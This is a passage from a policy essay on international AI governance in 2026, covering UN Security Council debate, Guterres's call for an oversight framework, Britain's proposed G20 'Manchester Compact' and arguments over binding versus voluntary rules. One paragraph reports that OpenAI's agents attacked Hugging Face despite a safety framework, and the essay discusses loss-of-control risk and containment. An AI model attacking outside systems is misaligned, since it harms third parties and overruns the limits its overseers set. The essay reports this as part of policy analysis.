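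A Council resolution could bind every UN member, but the United States, China or Russia could veto it. Kratsios told the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that Russia wanted talks between governments, based on consensus, that left each state to decide on its own controls. On those terms, companies would have no say and a single government could block an agreement. The meeting gave the companies' warnings an important audience, but a binding resolution looks unlikely while these positions last.

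On 23 November, at the close of an informal special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that they could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight. The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, concentrated on investment in developing countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Pledged chips would be easy to count, and they would give poorer countries a reason to join a safety agreement.

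The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that the work should include common ways to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI. He also repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, three days after the CCW failed to agree to any negotiations. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

Britain wants to use the G20, which it will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which people would remain able to intervene in AI systems, developers would report incidents and independent experts would check safety, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, none of which signed the 2026 Paris AI call. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI*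 (2026) argues that Britain needs support from both Washington and Beijing.

Any G20 member can refuse to agree to the communiqué, so the compact may shrink to a general statement that humans should stay in control. Britain could limit the damage by putting only that principle in the communiqué and letting willing members sign a gift basket on incident reporting. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the talks drag on, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a law, and other governments may ask why they should accept safeguards that Britain has not imposed on its own companies.

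### Binding rules now, or voluntary steps first

Bengio also asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get a regulator's permission before going ahead, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. People who want binding rules argue that voluntary promises are least reliable when they matter most, because a company that stops for safety reasons may lose its lead to one that continues. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe. However, the AI Security Institute wrote in its letter that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems. If both are right, companies should be holding back some of their work, but competition gives them a reason to continue it.

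OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework before its agents attacked Hugging Face. This voluntary framework did not prevent the attack, but neither did California's law, which was already in force. Supporters of licensing can reply that the law required OpenAI to follow a framework it had written itself, whereas a regulator with licensing powers could have demanded better containment beforehand. But the regulator would need staff who can recognise inadequate containment, and few governments have many such people.

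Supporters of starting with voluntary steps point out that nobody yet knows which rules work. A treaty could lock in today's tests just as new models make them outdated, and the United States would be unlikely to join. Ebner and colleagues recommend starting with shared risk categories and incident reporting, and eventually aiming for binding regulation. Several of the Latin American experts they interviewed thought soft law was the only realistic way to involve governments without raising fears for their sovereignty. Yet the survey's very few Latin American respondents mostly rated informal diplomacy low for effectiveness.

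Belfield noted that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and expanded later. But governments had already created the IAEA by treaty, so the example supports starting with narrow rules more than it supports starting with voluntary ones.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon dangerous failures could happen. If they are many years away, governments have time to try voluntary reporting, learn from it and legislate later. If they could happen within a year or two, a pledge that delays legislation may do more harm than good. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that President Trump and several AI executives reached an agreement in September 2026 based mainly on self-regulation. The companies could cite this agreement as a reason to postpone laws.

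A parliament could reduce that risk by passing a law with a delayed start. For example, the law could give companies twelve months to meet a voluntary reporting target, then automatically make reporting compulsory if an independent body found that they had missed it. Companies would then have a reason to make the voluntary system work, and ministers would not have to get a new law passed if that system failed.
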